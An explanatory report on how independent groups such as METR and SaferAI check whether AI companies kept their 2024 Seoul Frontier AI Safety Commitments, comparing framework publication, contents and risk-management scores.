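# Independent checks on whether AI companies kept their Seoul safety commitments

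## What the companies promised in Seoul and what outsiders can check

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will manage severe risks from their most advanced models, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to them then, and four joined later. Every company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess and limit these risks, and to set up internal accountability for keeping its promises.

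No official body monitors the signatories, so outside groups do the checking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the summits don't have a permanent secretariat that could do it. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the published frameworks and compares their contents. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, scores the frameworks on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The website AI Lab Watch has a scorecard of companies' safety practices, which its creator describes in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* as mostly "a collection of information". The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, grades companies on the Seoul promises in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, according to *New Report from The Midas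 Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the latest edition of a broader index, for which a panel of experts grades companies.

These groups read largely the same public documents but reached different findings about how the companies govern themselves. The findings differ partly because of how the promises were worded and partly because the groups asked different questions.

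### Who signed, and by when

*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government's press release from the day of the announcement, lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (which owns the laboratory Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025 that the UK government had added four companies that day: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

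The deadline for publishing a framework was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Both the Midas Project and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a survey by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, used that day as the due date. The four late signatories therefore had three days to publish. A checker has to decide whether to hold them to the deadline, and whether to count out of sixteen companies or twenty. The Midas Project's February 2025 report covered the original sixteen, while METR's list also includes the later four.

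Any such count leaves out some large developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), SaferAI's detailed study of the published documents, notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

### The eight commitments

The text has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, reproduces it in full. The first outcome concerns the management of risk. Under it, companies promise to:

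- (I) assess the risks of a model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- (II) set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation, and monitor how close each model comes to them;
- (III) explain how they will choose and apply the mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds;
- (IV) lay down what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all;
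- (V) keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment, number VI, on internal governance. The third, transparency, has two. Under Commitment VII, companies tell the public how they are implementing the first six. Under Commitment VIII, they explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company can keep this commitment by disclosing that it involves no outsiders.

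That is one of several places where the drafters gave the companies leeway. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. This discretionary language leaves a company free not to act, and because the company decides the scope of its own promise, an outsider can hardly show that it broke it. The transparency promise also has an exemption, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out at the time. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, but the public cannot see whether they do.

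The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. A signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue, without having published anything, that none of its models are covered.

The commitments allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, but require them to explain the change and their reasons in public updates. A company can therefore weaken its framework without breaking its word, but only if it explains the change publicly.

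### The governance commitment in its parts

In Commitment VI, signatories promise to adhere to Commitments I to V, partly by setting up a framework for governance and accountability inside the company, "continuously reviewing" it, and giving staff roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources". This gives a checker five things to look for, which leave very different amounts of public evidence: a framework, continuous review of it, roles, responsibilities, and sufficient resources.

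The framework in this sentence is the company's internal arrangement for deciding about risk and holding people to account, not its safety framework. Only the general transparency promise, which has an exemption, requires a company to publish it. In practice, outsiders look for a description of it inside the safety framework. If they find none, they still don't know whether the company has such an arrangement.

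Version numbers offer some evidence of review. By December 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework had reached version 3.0 and Anthropic's version 2.2, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But a new version shows only that the company revised some part of its framework, perhaps just the passages on biological weapons. If a company reviews its governance arrangements and changes nothing, outsiders cannot tell unless it announces the review. The text also does not specify how often reviews must happen to count as "continuously" reviewing.

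Roles and responsibilities are easier to find in published documents. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, the company's Safety Advisory Group "reviews and approves" its threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. Outsiders can therefore see what the group's job is, but they would need OpenAI's internal records to learn whether it has ever withheld approval.

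Sufficient resources are the hardest of the five to check. An outsider would need to know how many people work on the commitments, their budget and how much computing time they get for testing. The outsider would also need a standard for what is enough, which the Seoul text doesn't give. A company could appoint a head of safety with two assistants and claim to have met this part, and nobody could refute that from the wording alone.

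In Commitment VI, signatories promise to adhere to the first five commitments, so a company that has exemplary committees but skips its risk assessments has broken both Commitment I and Commitment VI. Checkers who look only for the committees test the means named in Commitment VI without testing whether the company adhered to the other five.

Commitment VI also omits three things that a risk management specialist would expect: a chief risk officer, board oversight, and internal audit, which is a check by staff who are independent of those responsible for the risk. Stelling and colleagues look for all three because their criteria come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company can therefore do everything listed in Commitment VI and still get a low governance score from SaferAI.

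### What a safety framework is

METR introduced the idea of these documents in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September, eight months before Seoul. When Stelling and colleagues did their study, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one. Companies give the documents different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. Stelling and colleagues define them as documents that outline a company's risk management practices and justify why those practices keep risk at an acceptable level.

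Most frameworks center on a conditional rule. The company names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. It tests its models against that level, and if a model reaches it, the company applies the protections or holds the model back.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR excerpts, has a threshold of this kind for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices, people with only a basic technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the same novices could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development and may not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize"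 the risk of severe harm.

To apply this rule, somebody at OpenAI has to judge how much help is meaningful and when safeguards are sufficient. The second judgment comes when the company has a finished model that it would like to sell. The governance commitment matters to the other promises because the outcome may depend on who makes these decisions and who can object to them.

### Four questions an outsider can ask

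Outsiders can ask whether a company published a framework, what the framework contains, how good it is, and whether the company has followed it. Each question needs more evidence than the one before, and public documents are enough to answer only the first two.

To confirm that a company published its framework, a checker needs the document and its date. The checker also has to read the document and use a little judgment, because the signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and a general statement about responsible AI would not meet that description. Careful readers will seldom disagree for long about whether a document does.

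Outsiders can also check a document's contents by reading it. In a presence test, a checker lists elements, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, and marks whether each one is there. The results are easy for others to verify, but they don't distinguish firm promises from weak ones. OpenAI's rule on biological weapons would pass a presence test for capability thresholds, and so would a much vaguer rule at another company.

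The Seoul text gives little basis for judging a document's quality because it uses terms like "sufficient" resources and "appropriate" assessments, so a checker has to choose a standard and defend it. SaferAI bases its standard on established risk management and scores a company higher for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators could disagree about particular scores, and they publish their reasoning for each score so that readers can contest it.

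They also concede that their method can establish whether a framework describes a process, and how fully, but not whether the process is any good. A company could define its thresholds clearly but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could promise outside audits and then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to do them properly. To find such faults, a checker would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work. On the third question, then, outsiders can judge the quality of what a company has written if they have criteria to judge it by, but they mostly can't judge the process behind it.

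Outsiders can answer the fourth question from public documents only when a company promised to publish something and did not. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although xAI's framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. This case is open to some dispute, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, when the framework was still a draft, and xAI did not replace it with a final version until August. Outsiders cannot check promises about internal conduct this way, because only the company knows whether a committee met, whether its advice changed a decision, or whether a safety team got the staff it asked for.

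The most serious promises are also difficult to check because they are conditional. A company that has pledged to halt development at a certain threshold is not required to act until a model reaches it, and the company normally runs and interprets the tests itself. An outsider who sees no halt cannot tell whether the company never reached the threshold or reached it and continued.

For these reasons, a rating based on documents may be too low for a company with strong internal practices and little paperwork, and too high for one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent auditing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes a similar remedy, in which an independent party assesses whether a company follows its own framework.

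A California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all Seoul signatories, signed a new pledge with the US government that centers on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Like the Seoul commitments, this pledge is voluntary. It will help outsiders answer the fourth question only if the auditors can see the companies' internal records and the public can see the auditors' findings.

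## Finding out what was published and what it contains: METR's list and comparison

METR published its list of safety frameworks online on 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit opened. The list is the closest thing the signatories have to a public register. METR links to each company's framework and names the signatories that have not published one.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

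By December 2025, twelve signatories had published a safety framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published something else. IBM summarized its existing AI governance practices, without a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or an appliance rather than in a data center.

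The twelve consist of ten of the original sixteen signatories plus Magic and Nvidia, two of the four that joined in February 2025. Nine of the twelve are American. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, but adds that the problem is not specific to China. It counts eight signatories that broke the promise, which are METR's six plus IBM and Samsung.

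The usual count is twelve frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues also assessed twelve, but the total depends a little on what one accepts as a framework. A lenient checker could count fourteen, because METR describes what IBM and Samsung published as "similar documents" in a footnote to its comparison. A strict checker might count only eleven and leave out Cohere's, which mostly concerns risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. The Seoul promise was to publish a framework focused on severe risks.

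Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve frameworks and dated each one. The earliest versions are these:

| Company | Framework | Earliest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 |
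| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2 July 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 9 February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | 10 February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 11 February 2025 |
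| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 17 February 2025 |

Three companies had a framework before the Seoul summit, though Google DeepMind's was only four days old. Seven published theirs within two weeks of one another in February 2025, around the deadline. That timing suggests that the deadline led companies to publish, or at least influenced when they did. Cohere was a day late if the deadline was the opening of the Paris summit. Nvidia was a week late, but it had signed the commitments only ten days before it published.

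### What has changed in 2026

As far as the public record shows, the number is still twelve. Zhu's collection runs to the end of July 2026 and covers the same twelve companies, with none added since Nvidia. But Zhu was tracking revisions rather than searching for new publishers, so the collection is weaker evidence about the other eight signatories than about the twelve.

A company that is missing from METR's list might still have an unpublished framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Giving a framework only to the AI Office would not satisfy the Seoul promise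 to publish one.

The text of the documents did change in 2026. Zhu records new versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, while OpenAI left its main framework unchanged and added a companion document. METR now lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, five versions after the one it used for its last full comparison. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have never issued a second version.

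METR's comparison dates from December 2025. Half of the texts it describes are now out of date, and some of its findings may be too. For instance, METR counts Naver as having a schedule for evaluations because Naver aimed to test its systems every quarter, but Naver dropped that goal in July 2026.

### From three companies to twelve

The comparison is called *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. For the August 2024 edition, METR read the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found eight elements that all three shared. METR updated the document that November. By March 2025 nine more companies had published frameworks, and METR checked them for the same elements. It also split one element, conditions for halting development and deployment, into two, which brought the total to nine.

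The first edition left out two frameworks that already existed. METR mentioned Magic's only in a footnote, as "another relevant policy", and did not mention Naver's. A month later, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four frameworks, including Magic's but not Naver's. From March 2025, METR counted both Magic's and Naver's in full. Magic had not revised its document, so METR had changed what it was willing to include.

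The nine elements are:

- **Capability thresholds:** the levels of ability that trigger new protections.
- **Weight security:** measures to stop outsiders from getting hold of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.
- **Deployment mitigations:** limits on access to the model and on its behavior, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or monitoring what it produces.
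- **Conditions for halting deployment:** a commitment to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate protections are in place.
- **Conditions for halting development:** the same commitment for training and other development work.
- **Capability elicitation:** an intention to test models in a way that brings out everything they can do.
- **Evaluation frequency:** a timetable for testing, for instance before deployment, during training and afterwards.
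- **Accountability:** internal and external oversight to ensure that the company carries out its framework.
- **Updates:** an intention to revise the framework periodically, with a procedure for doing so.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do when tested. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will seem to know very little if the company tests it by asking such questions. Someone who later found a way around the refusals, or stole the model's weights and removed the refusals, would have a much more dangerous model than the test suggested. Companies that take elicitation seriously therefore test versions that hardly ever refuse, and give them tools and carefully written prompts.

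METR drew these elements from the early frameworks of three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It did not start from risk management in other industries, as SaferAI did, or work through the Seoul text clause by clause. Anything missing from all three frameworks therefore could not become an element. For example, none of the nine elements corresponds to Commitment V, a promise to keep investing in the ability to assess and limit risks. It is also unsurprising that the three companies have all nine elements in the later editions.

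### How the presence test works

METR defines each element, briefly explains why it matters, and quotes the relevant passages company by company. A table at the front shows which companies' frameworks contain each element. METR gives no partial marks, scores or rankings, and has no rule for how much of its definition a passage must meet.

The quotations are the most valuable part of the document because a reader who doubts that a company's policy includes a given element can read the passage METR relied on and judge for themselves. That is harder with a rating, which may combine dozens of judgments into one number.

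The December 2025 edition also quotes the matching parts of the EU's Code of Practice and of SB 53, the California law on large AI developers. METR found relevant passages in the Code for all nine elements but quotes SB 53 for only seven, with nothing on elicitation or on halting development. On some points, regulators now ask for more than the companies had promised. Under the Code, signatories test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", whereas five of the twelve frameworks have no passage on elicitation. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but several frameworks give no interval for reviews.

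METR warns that such a gap does not necessarily mean a company is breaking the rules. The company may fall outside a rule's scope, the rule may not be in force yet, METR may have missed a passage, or the company may keep its compliance documents elsewhere. On 19 December 2025, according to Zhu, Anthropic issued a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

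### The counts

The table gives the number of frameworks, out of twelve, in which METR found each element in its March and December 2025 editions.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Not found in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Weight security | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
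| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Evaluation frequency | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | none |
| Updates | 12 | 12 | none |

METR does not add up the results for each company, but doing so shows that six have all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. The totals separate the thinner documents from the fuller ones, but they can't show whether Meta's framework, for example, is better than Anthropic's, because both have all nine elements.

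Between March and December the counts rose for four elements, and some of this rise reflected progress by the companies. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, in which METR found accountability provisions and conditions for halting deployment that it had not found before. METR also stopped counting xAI under evaluation frequency, but it added Meta to that element in the same edition, so the total stayed at nine and the table shows neither change.

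The other four changes do not reflect new promises. METR newly found deployment mitigations at Cohere, and conditions for halting development and accountability provisions at Nvidia, although neither company had revised its framework. The fourth change concerns the timing of Meta's evaluations. Meta did edit a few passages in late March 2025 without announcing a new version, but none of the edits that Zhu lists concerns that timing. METR seems to have reread the same text and judged it differently. Four reversals among 108 marks is a low rate, and a careful checker should reread. But these reversals account for most of the rise in the counts, so the two editions are not good evidence that the frameworks improved over those nine months.

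### Two promises to halt development

METR found that eight of the frameworks set conditions for halting development, the most drastic step in any of them. Microsoft's and Nvidia's are among the eight, but their conditions are worded very differently.

Under Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, the company will "pause development and deployment" if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and will not resume until it has mitigations that can deal with the risk. Microsoft still has considerable discretion, because it judges for itself whether a mitigation is sufficient. But an employee who thought the company had found such a risk could cite this commitment to argue that work had to stop.

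Nvidia describes its approach as early detection of risks "coupled with mechanisms to pause development when necessary". It does not say what would make a pause necessary, who would decide, or what would have to happen before work resumed. Strictly speaking, it says only that it has the means to pause, not that it will. If Nvidia's tests found something alarming and the company continued development, it would be very hard to show that it had contradicted this statement.

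The two sentences count the same in a presence test. Nvidia's is also one of the passages METR changed its mind about, since it had left the company out in March. Either reading is defensible, which is a problem for any test that allows only two answers.

The other frameworks also vary. G42 sets out a scale of security levels and must pause further work on a model's capabilities if it can't reach the level the model requires. Google DeepMind gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable for further development or deployment, such as when its security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. Readers have to infer that the company would stop if none of these circumstances applied. METR cites the same passage as evidence for both kinds of halting.

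METR counts OpenAI, but not Magic, as having the element on halting deployment, though a passage from Magic is arguably stronger than the two METR quotes for OpenAI. Under those two, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Neither obliges the company to hold a model back, although METR quotes a firmer OpenAI sentence under capability thresholds. In the Magic passage, which METR files under evaluation frequency, Magic writes that before publicly deploying models beyond the current frontier in coding, it will test them for dangerous capabilities and make sure it has sufficient protections.

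The elements that METR found in all twelve frameworks deserve the most caution, because its criteria for them may just be easy to meet. For example, METR's definition of updates includes a procedure for revising the framework. Google DeepMind has such a procedure and will assess at least once a year whether its framework is still adequate and whether the company has adhered to it. Cohere writes only that it will update its document as it develops new best practices, and Naver that it will update its own continuously. METR counts both, although neither quoted passage contains a procedure. METR also found accountability in all twelve frameworks, and the passages it lists under that element differ at least as widely.

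### Nine sets of thresholds that do not line up

A count can also make companies seem to agree more than they do. Nine companies have capability thresholds, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies set them ad hoc and with little justification, so the thresholds are inconsistent across companies. The paper classes METR's comparison as structural, meaning that it identifies the parts that frameworks share but doesn't determine whether those parts are equivalent.

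The passages on biological and chemical weapons that METR collected support this. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, and Amazon measures that help against other publicly available research and tools, with no fixed year. Amazon's baseline therefore rises as public tools improve, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold and remain below Amazon's. Amazon's threshold also requires help with deploying the weapon, whereas OpenAI's covers only creating it.

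xAI's rule is of another kind altogether. The company will deploy a model if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. This measures how often the model answers, and hardly touches what it knows. A model that could guide somebody through every step of making a weapon would pass as long as it nearly always refused. METR counts this as a capability threshold along with the others, though a strict reader might call it a test of safeguards.

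*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that a company's protections do less good if its competitors don't adopt comparable ones. If one company restricts a model because it has crossed a threshold and a rival releases an equally capable model under a looser definition of that threshold, people who want to misuse such a model will use the rival's. METR's table would still list both companies as having thresholds.

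### What the comparison is good for

A company whose framework has all nine elements can't claim that METR has approved it. METR calls its comparison "descriptive, not prescriptive", and writes on the page with the list that including a document "should not be considered an endorsement of [its] substance". The disclaimer is useful because METR has worked with several of the listed companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, draws partly on the nine elements, but METR states that the example doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

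Two other bodies have published similar descriptive surveys. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists in its references. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, wrote an issue brief on the components of frameworks.

The comparison puts the relevant sentences of twelve long documents next to each other, which saves anyone checking the Seoul commitments a lot of reading and helps them find gaps. Commitment IV covers halting both development and deployment. By METR's marks, six companies have conditions for halting both, Amazon, Naver and xAI have them only for deployment, and Magic and Nvidia have them only for development. Cohere has neither, and it also lacks the capability thresholds that Commitment II calls for.

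These gaps are better evidence than the positive marks, because even a vague sentence is enough for a positive mark, and METR's readers did not find one. But the gaps are not proof. Commitment II does not require a company to define its thresholds by capability, so a framework could satisfy it in another way. Also, all four reversals in 2025 changed a mark from absent to present, so METR's readers are more likely to have missed a passage than to have imagined one. A checker should read Cohere's framework in full before accusing the company of breaking Commitment IV.

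## Scoring the frameworks against risk-management standards: SaferAI's ratings

METR's presence test gives the same mark to Microsoft's promise to pause development and to Nvidia's much vaguer one. SaferAI tries to measure the difference by comparing each framework with established practice in other high-risk industries and giving each company a percentage score. It has released three sets of scores, in October 2024, in July 2025, and in the paper by Stelling and colleagues, published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026.

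### The first round, October 2024

SaferAI graded six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, which SaferAI labeled "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and gave xAI zero. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said xAI had published barely anything about risk management and hoped it would do so within six months. xAI published its draft framework four months later.

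The researchers read everything the companies had made public, including model cards and research papers. Safety frameworks alone would have given them little to grade, because Meta, Mistral AI and xAI did not have one yet. These three also scored lowest.

SaferAI graded how well a company identifies risks, whether it sets a limit on acceptable risk and measures its models against that limit, and how it plans to reduce risk. It left out internal governance for the time being. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about the method, SaferAI explained that governance affects performance in all the other areas, so scoring it separately might count the same strength twice. For example, a company with a vigilant risk committee will probably also have better plans for reducing risk, and would get credit for both.

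### July 2025: new documents, new criteria

In its second round, SaferAI rated the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks, based only on those frameworks. It replaced the old scale with percentages and the old criteria with 65 new ones. It also scored governance after all, as a fourth area with a quarter of the total weight. The Future of Life Institute noted in its newsletter that SaferAI rated every company's risk management weak or very weak.

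The table shows the scores of the companies from the first round. SaferAI gave Anthropic 2.2 out of 5, which equals 44%. The 2024 figure for Google DeepMind is an estimate based on two reports. Semafor reported that the company had twice Meta's score that year, and MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) put Meta's score at 14%.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
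|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | about 28% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |
| Mistral AI | "very weak" | not rated | not rated |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each lost eight or nine points between the first two rounds. It is hard to know why, because SaferAI had changed nearly every part of its analysis since 2024, although Semafor described it as the same. A company could have lost points because it weakened its promises, or because SaferAI no longer counted research that had earned the company credit before. To separate these causes, somebody would have to score the 2024 frameworks with the 2025 criteria.

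Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for reading only the frameworks. The first is that a framework formally commits a company to keep doing something, whereas a research paper may describe something it did once. Anthropic, for instance, described in 2022 how it had searched its models for unforeseen dangers, but its framework doesn't mention this, so outsiders can't tell whether the company still does it. The second is fairness, since large companies publish far more than small ones and would get more credit. The third is that model cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

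These are good reasons, but the change probably hurt Google DeepMind in particular. Campos told TIME, which covered the round on 17 July 2025, that the company scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. Adding governance also lowered its score, which would be 23% instead of 20% on the December 2025 figures if governance did not count.

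Governance does not explain Anthropic's fall, since it is the company's best area and without it the company would score 29% instead of 34%. TIME attributed the fall partly to a May 2025 revision that removed some of Anthropic's commitments on insider threats. SaferAI's researchers told TIME that their more detailed method also accounted for some of the differences between rounds.

The gains of Meta and xAI are easier to interpret because neither company had a framework in October 2024 and both had one by July 2025. They probably did not gain from SaferAI's decision to read fewer documents, though the new criteria may have helped them a little.

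Mistral AI dropped out of the ratings because it never published a framework. In 2024, companies that published very little got very low scores, but since 2025 such companies have not been scored. Anyone who uses the ratings to check the Seoul commitments should therefore add the missing signatories at the bottom of the ranking.

SaferAI kept its method fixed after July 2025, so the second and third columns of the table are comparable. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the researchers were working on the paper. Anthropic's score fell by a point even though the researchers had assessed the same version of its framework, which suggests that one-point differences mean very little.

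As far as the public record shows, SaferAI hasn't scored the frameworks since. The revised paper mentions version 3 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, but doesn't score it.

### How SaferAI arrives at a score

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from a template for AI risk management that it had published earlier in 2025. The template combines practices from older high-risk industries with practices that AI companies had already developed. The criteria fall into four groups, which SaferAI calls dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total:

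- **Risk identification:** whether the company covers the known risks, searches for unknown ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it states the most risk it will accept, and turns that limit into thresholds it can measure.
- **Risk treatment:** whether it specifies its security measures and safeguards in advance, shows that they are good enough, and keeps checking them.
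- **Risk governance:** who decides about risk, who advises and challenges them, who audits the process, and what the company reports outside.

Risk analysis is the most technical of these. SaferAI wants a company to start from its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The company then needs pairs of thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for danger, usually based on the model's capabilities, and one for protection, such as fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeeding. If a model reaches the danger threshold, the company has to meet the protection threshold or stop. The company should also explain why a model that meets both thresholds stays within the risk tolerance.

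For every criterion SaferAI has a checklist, and it gives each company one of seven scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the matter |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | It addresses it partially, with few details |
| 50% | It addresses it moderately, with important gaps |
| 75% | It addresses it well, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It addresses it excellently and comprehensively |
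| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The scale's steps are smaller at the two ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to distinguish a company that barely mentions a practice from one that ignores it, and thought the middle needed less precision.

SaferAI gives lower scores for discretionary language because outsiders should be able to learn from a framework, before a danger arises, what a company will do, and they learn little from "we may consider." Only OpenAI and G42 describe any outside check on whether their safeguards against misuse work, but both leave the check to their own discretion, and both score 25%. For some criteria, a company can make up for weak wording or a missing internal process by bringing in outside auditors or evaluators.

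One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and a second gave them for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check that the reasoning was sound and that the team had treated the companies consistently. Scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 scores. For each score, SaferAI published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, which total over 100,000 words.

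This division of labor makes comparisons between companies more reliable than comparisons between dimensions. If the researcher who scored governance was a little more generous than the other researcher, governance would look stronger across the industry, and checking for consistency between companies would not reveal it. The reviewers also started from the first scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent scorings would have been.

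### Rebuilding Anthropic's score

Anthropic's result for risk identification shows how single judgments turn into a percentage. The dimension has three parts:

| Part | Weight | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Covering known risks | 40% | 37.5% |
| Searching for unknown risks | 20% | 0% |
| Modeling how risks lead to harm | 40% | 28.5% |

The 37.5% is the average of two criteria. Anthropic got 50% for its coverage of the risks in the research literature and 25% for explaining why it leaves some of them out. The 28.5% combines several criteria in the same way. Multiplying each score by its weight gives 15, 0 and 11.4 points, so Anthropic scores 26% for risk identification.

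It scores 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance. Its overall score, the average of the four categories, is 34%, the highest of any company.

### The results

The totals range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company reaches 50% in any of the four dimensions. Some figures differ by a few points between the paper's text, main table and appendix, so the totals and dimension scores here come from the main table. The right-hand column shows how many of METR's nine elements each framework contains.

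| Company | SaferAI's score | METR's elements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 9 |
| G42 | 24% | 9 |
| Meta | 21% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 5 |
| xAI | 16% | 6 |
| Magic | 11% | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | 4 |

The two checks mostly agree. The six companies with all nine elements also have the six highest scores, although Amazon ties with Microsoft. Magic is the clearest exception, with seven elements but a score of only 11%, so its framework covers many topics but few in depth.

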